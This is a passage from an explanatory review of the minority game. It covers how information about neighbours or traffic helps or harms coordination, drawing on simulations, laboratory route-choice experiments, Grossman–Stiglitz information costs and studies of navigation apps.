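In the last row, every informed agent sees the crowd clearly and leaves it, so only uninformed agents join the old winning side. Three quarters of them do, and (1 − p) × ¾ equals one half at p = ⅓. The "half the population" figure therefore depends on the grid. Burgos and colleagues found that local information improved coordination on rings, grids and random networks, though their agents had no strategy tables.

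Bars and roads rarely have room for exactly half of the people who might use them. If a bar holds 60% of the population and 60% intend to go, nobody needs to change plans. But an informed agent who sees most of its four neighbours heading for the bar would still stay at home. If everyone were informed, only about 39% would go, leaving more than a third of the places empty. To avoid this, agents would have to know the capacity and oppose their neighbours only when more than 60% of them were going. An agent with four neighbours can measure that share only in steps of 25 percentage points.

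The way agents choose among their strategies matters most, because it creates the crowding that informed agents reduce. Bottazzi, Devetag and Dosi (2001), in *Adaptive Learning and Emergent Coordination in Minority Games*, simulated agents who choose among their strategies with some randomness instead of always using the one with the highest score. The randomness made the population more efficient than perfectly rational and fully informed players would be, though the population took longer to settle. They found that the long-run outcome depends strongly on the learning rule.

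As Kets notes, most of the learning processes that economists use lead the players of a minority game to the most even split. A population that learned in one of these ways would have no crowd for informed agents to oppose, and agents reacting to their neighbours could only disturb the even split.

### Information in laboratory groups

Human players fall between these cases. Kets reviews experiments on the minority game and two related games. In a market-entry game, players either enter a market whose payoff falls as more players enter or stay out for a fixed payoff. In a route-choice game, they pick one of several roads that slow down as they fill. In all three games, the average number of people choosing each option quickly comes close to the equilibrium, but individuals keep switching and the fluctuations persist. These fluctuations differ from those of players who follow the symmetric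 equilibrium, which in the minority game means tossing coins.

The effect of information depends on its kind. Bottazzi and Devetag varied how many past winning sides the players of a minority game could see. Groups that saw more than one past round did significantly better than groups that saw only the last, and groups that saw an intermediate number did best. When players could also see what each of the others had chosen, they switched sides less often and tended to stay on a side that had just won.

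In a market-entry experiment by Erev and Rapoport, information about other players' actions could lower average payoffs. Duffy and Hopkins found that players of the same game, given feedback on others' choices, sorted themselves into a stable split after many rounds. Kets suggests that this feedback lets players signal that they are committed to entering, which deters others. Commitment doesn't have this effect in the minority game. If the other players have divided evenly and committed to their sides, the last player turns whichever side it joins into the majority and loses either way, so it has no reason to avoid either side.

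Noussair and Qiao (2026), in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, compared groups in which nobody, half of the players or everybody had information. They ran 36 groups in China and 12 in the United States, each with six people who repeatedly chose between two routes. The wide route cost each driver on it one point per driver using it, and the narrow route cost two points per driver. The best split is four to two, which costs every driver 4 points. Players who chose independently with the equilibrium probabilities would have an average cost of about 4.67 points. Details of the design and results are in their *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025).

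Each group played 40 rounds in each condition, in varying order. After every round, informed drivers learned how many people had taken each route. Uninformed drivers saw only their own earnings, which gave only a vague idea of the traffic because they included a random amount that changed every round. The table uses the first two parts of each session, because uninformed groups did better in the third part, after practice in the other conditions.

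| Informed drivers out of six | Average cost, rounds 1–10 | Average cost, rounds 31–40 | Standard deviation of numbers on the wide route, rounds 1–10 | The same, rounds 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60 | 4.56 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 4.57 | 4.44 | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 4.72 | 4.34 | 1.15 | 0.82 |

At first, fully informed groups paid significantly more than uninformed ones, and the number of their drivers on the wide route fluctuated most. By the last ten rounds they paid significantly less. The groups with three informed drivers did not differ significantly from either in these data. Among the American groups, half-informed groups had the lowest average cost throughout, but there were only 12 such groups.

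The fully informed groups improved because they learned to stay put. In the first part of the sessions, they split four to two in two successive rounds 6% of the time during the first ten rounds and 38% during the last ten. The uninformed groups barely changed, from 10% to 11%.

Caridi and Ceva's fully informed agents never improve in this way, because their rule for responding to neighbours is fixed. Only the early rounds of the experiment resemble their result. The comparison is loose because Noussair and Qiao's drivers saw past traffic but not each other's intentions, and their groups were small. Also, at the best split every driver does equally well, whereas a minority game always has losers who might want to switch.

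In the half-informed groups, informed drivers paid significantly less than uninformed drivers over the first part, averaging 4.49 against 4.63. Noussair and Qiao simulated two kinds of learning model, and both had predicted that uninformed drivers would do better by leaving the informed ones to chase the emptier route.

### When information has a price

Caridi and Ceva's agents don't pay for information and can't choose whether to have it. In Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), traders buy an asset with an uncertain return, and anyone can pay a fee c to learn part of that return in advance. Informed traders buy more when the news is good, which raises the price, so traders who did not pay can infer some of the news from the price. As more traders pay, the others can infer more from the price, and paying the fee gives less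 of an advantage.

Traders stop paying when the informed and the uninformed expect to do equally well. If a measures how strongly traders dislike risk, this happens when

Var(return | price) / Var(return | news) = e^(2ac).

The left side compares the uncertainty left for someone who sees only the price with that left for someone who also knows the news. With ac = 0.05, uninformed traders accept about 10% more variance to avoid the fee. This balance exists only because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price, so traders can't infer the news exactly from it. Without those changes, the price would fully reveal the news and nobody would pay for it. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no news and paying would be worthwhile again.

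Too many informed agents also destroy the advantage of being informed in the informed-agent game, but here the advantage first grows as more agents become informed. In the balance calculation for a crowded round where three quarters of the agents intend to join the old winning side, informed agents are 18 percentage points more likely to win than uninformed agents at p = 0.11, 36 points at p = 0.3 and 47 points just below the turning point. The advantage grows because informed agents see only other informed agents, so each additional one gives the others more to see. Just past the turning point, the old winning side starts to win again, and informed agents become 47 points less likely to win than uninformed agents.

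If agents can choose and information is free, they gain by becoming informed when the informed share is below the turning point and by ignoring their neighbours when it is above. The share should therefore drift towards the turning point, where the population does best. But suppose that information costs a tenth of a point per round, a win earns one point, and half of the rounds are crowded. Buying information is then worthwhile only if at least 12% of the population is already informed. A population that starts with fewer informed agents would never begin to buy, although a larger informed group would benefit everyone. Grossman and Stiglitz's traders don't face this barrier, because the first buyer gains the most.

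News about a company's profits stays true no matter how many traders act on it, but neighbours' plans change once the neighbours act on what they see.

In the fourth part of each session, Noussair and Qiao also let drivers choose whether to be informed at a randomly drawn price, which could be a fee or a bonus. Seventeen groups ended up with no informed driver, 12 with one, 12 with all six and seven with a number in between. Average costs did not differ significantly among groups with none, one or six informed drivers. The drawn price affected how many people chose to be informed, so the counts do not show what share of people would end up informed in a market.

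One of Noussair and Qiao's learning models estimates what each driver would gain from becoming informed. A driver can save more than 1.5 points a round if nobody else is informed, at most 0.5 if one other driver is, at most 0.02 if two are, and nothing if three or more are. The return to information falls as more drivers have it, as in Grossman and Stiglitz, because drivers learn about everyone's traffic, not just that of other informed drivers. These figures are only suggestive, because the model wrongly predicted which half of a half-informed group would pay less.

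### Drivers with navigation apps

Traffic has a further source of harm that does not require anyone to overreact. Suppose that 100 drivers can take a motorway that always takes 60 minutes or a back road that takes 0.6 minutes for every driver on it. Uninformed drivers stay on the motorway out of habit, and drivers with an app take whichever road is faster. If a share q has the app, the average trip in minutes is

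60(1 − q) + 60q².

| Share with the app | Average trip |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60 minutes |
| 25% | 48.75 minutes |
| 50% | 45 minutes |
| 75% | 48.75 minutes |
| 100% | 60 minutes |

Travel time is shortest at half adoption, and full adoption erases the gain even though no driver makes a mistake. Each new user of the back road saves time or loses none, but also slows everyone already on it. Transport researchers call the end state a Wardrop equilibrium, in which no driver can get a faster trip by switching routes.

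*Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility* (2017) gives an illustrative calculation for the I-210, a freeway in the Los Angeles area. With no app users, most traffic stays on the freeway, which is slower than the nearby streets. Travel times become equal when about 17% of drivers use an app. Equal travel times do not necessarily minimize the average travel time, as the two-road example shows.

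The model in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) also has two routes, but drivers react continuously to changes in travel time. When app users nearly always follow the recommendations, the traffic settles close to a Wardrop equilibrium, and a high share of app users is likely to make the network less efficient. Average travel time can rise, and some drivers who want to use the roads may not get through.

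Informed drivers can also lose their advantage as their group grows. *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2018) models groups of travellers who subscribe to different information services, each of which sends an imperfect signal about road conditions, such as whether there has been an accident. Of two groups, one has an advantage over the other if and only if it is smaller than a certain size. When travellers can choose their service, subscriptions settle where everyone expects the same travel cost, so nobody wants to switch. The informed-agent game also has a threshold, but these travellers can leave a service that no longer helps them.

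Information can even harm the people who receive it. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, asked when learning about additional roads makes drivers worse off. In the original Braess's paradox, building a new road makes everyone's trip longer. They proved that the informational version cannot happen in one class of networks, which includes any set of separate parallel roads. In every network outside this class, the paradox occurs for some set of travel times on the roads.

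The minority game's two sides correspond to two separate roads, the simplest network in the safe class, so the harm in a fully informed population must have another cause. The simulations suggest the cause is that the agents all react at once and never reach an equilibrium.

*An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* (Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues, 2017) tested a related paradox on a network outside the safe class, where a link connects two otherwise separate routes. The link's condition varied at random, and drivers learned it along the way in one arrangement but not in the other. Twelve groups of 12 participants played 20 rounds under each arrangement. Information raised average travel costs in 11 of the 12 groups, in line with the paradox, yet it made travel less variable. In the minority game, low volatility implies high efficiency only because the two sides are alike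 and the average split is even.

For real cities, the best evidence comes from simulation. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) combined GPS data and road networks for Florence, Milan and Rome with recommendations from leading navigation services, and varied the share of drivers who follow the recommendations. At low adoption, the services reduced CO₂ emissions. Beyond a threshold that depended on the city and the service, the savings shrank, disappeared or turned into extra emissions.

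The simulated harm arises much as crowding does in the minority game. As adoption increases, drivers' routes become less varied and traffic concentrates on fewer roads. At full adoption, routes were up to 14% less diverse than when everyone ignored the advice. However, the harm is measured in emissions, not travel times, and the adoption levels are simulated. None of these studies measured a city's traffic before and after its drivers began using navigation apps.

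### The dispute over the agents

Kets gives the best defence of agents who use randomly assigned tables. In a minority game, whether a rule is sensible depends on what the other agents do. Leaving a road because it was crowded yesterday, for example, is a good idea only if enough other drivers stay. A modeller who selects plausible rules may therefore build the answer into the model. Random tables avoid this choice, and opposing rules still emerge during play.

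In a route-choice experiment by Selten and colleagues, participants followed different rules. Some left a road after finding it congested, while others stayed because they expected the rest to leave. The minority game also reproduces average behaviour close to equilibrium with persistent fluctuations, whereas most learning models in economics predict that players will settle down.

The model's simplicity also helps answer Caridi and Ceva's question. Every agent follows the same rules at p = 0.11 as at p = 1, so only the number of informed agents can cause the reversal. A laboratory experiment with human players could not guarantee that the rules stay the same, because people change how they respond as they gain experience.

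The main objection is that the agents neither optimise nor resemble people. Kets points out that an agent could gain an edge by considering more strategies, but the rules give it a fixed number. Each agent also ignores its own effect on the result when it scores unused strategies. Kets grants that this shortcut reasonably describes players who cannot do the full calculation, but the crowding depends on this particular mistake.

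The evidence about people is also mixed. Selten and colleagues could not classify 42% of their participants by the rules they used. These participants may have followed odd rules that work well in combination, like the random tables, or something the model lacks. The model also implies that showing players one another's individual choices should make no difference, since its agents use only the record of winning sides, but in many experiments it does.

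The objection applies more to the harm at high informed shares than to the benefit at low ones. When everyone is informed, agents lose most of their rounds but keep opposing their neighbours throughout the game. A person who lost that often would probably try something else, as the fully informed drivers in Noussair and Qiao's experiment seem to have done within 40 rounds. The harm is more likely to persist where something other than users' own judgement keeps them responding in the same way. For example, drivers may keep following a navigation service that sends many of them the same advice, because they may never see how many others received it.
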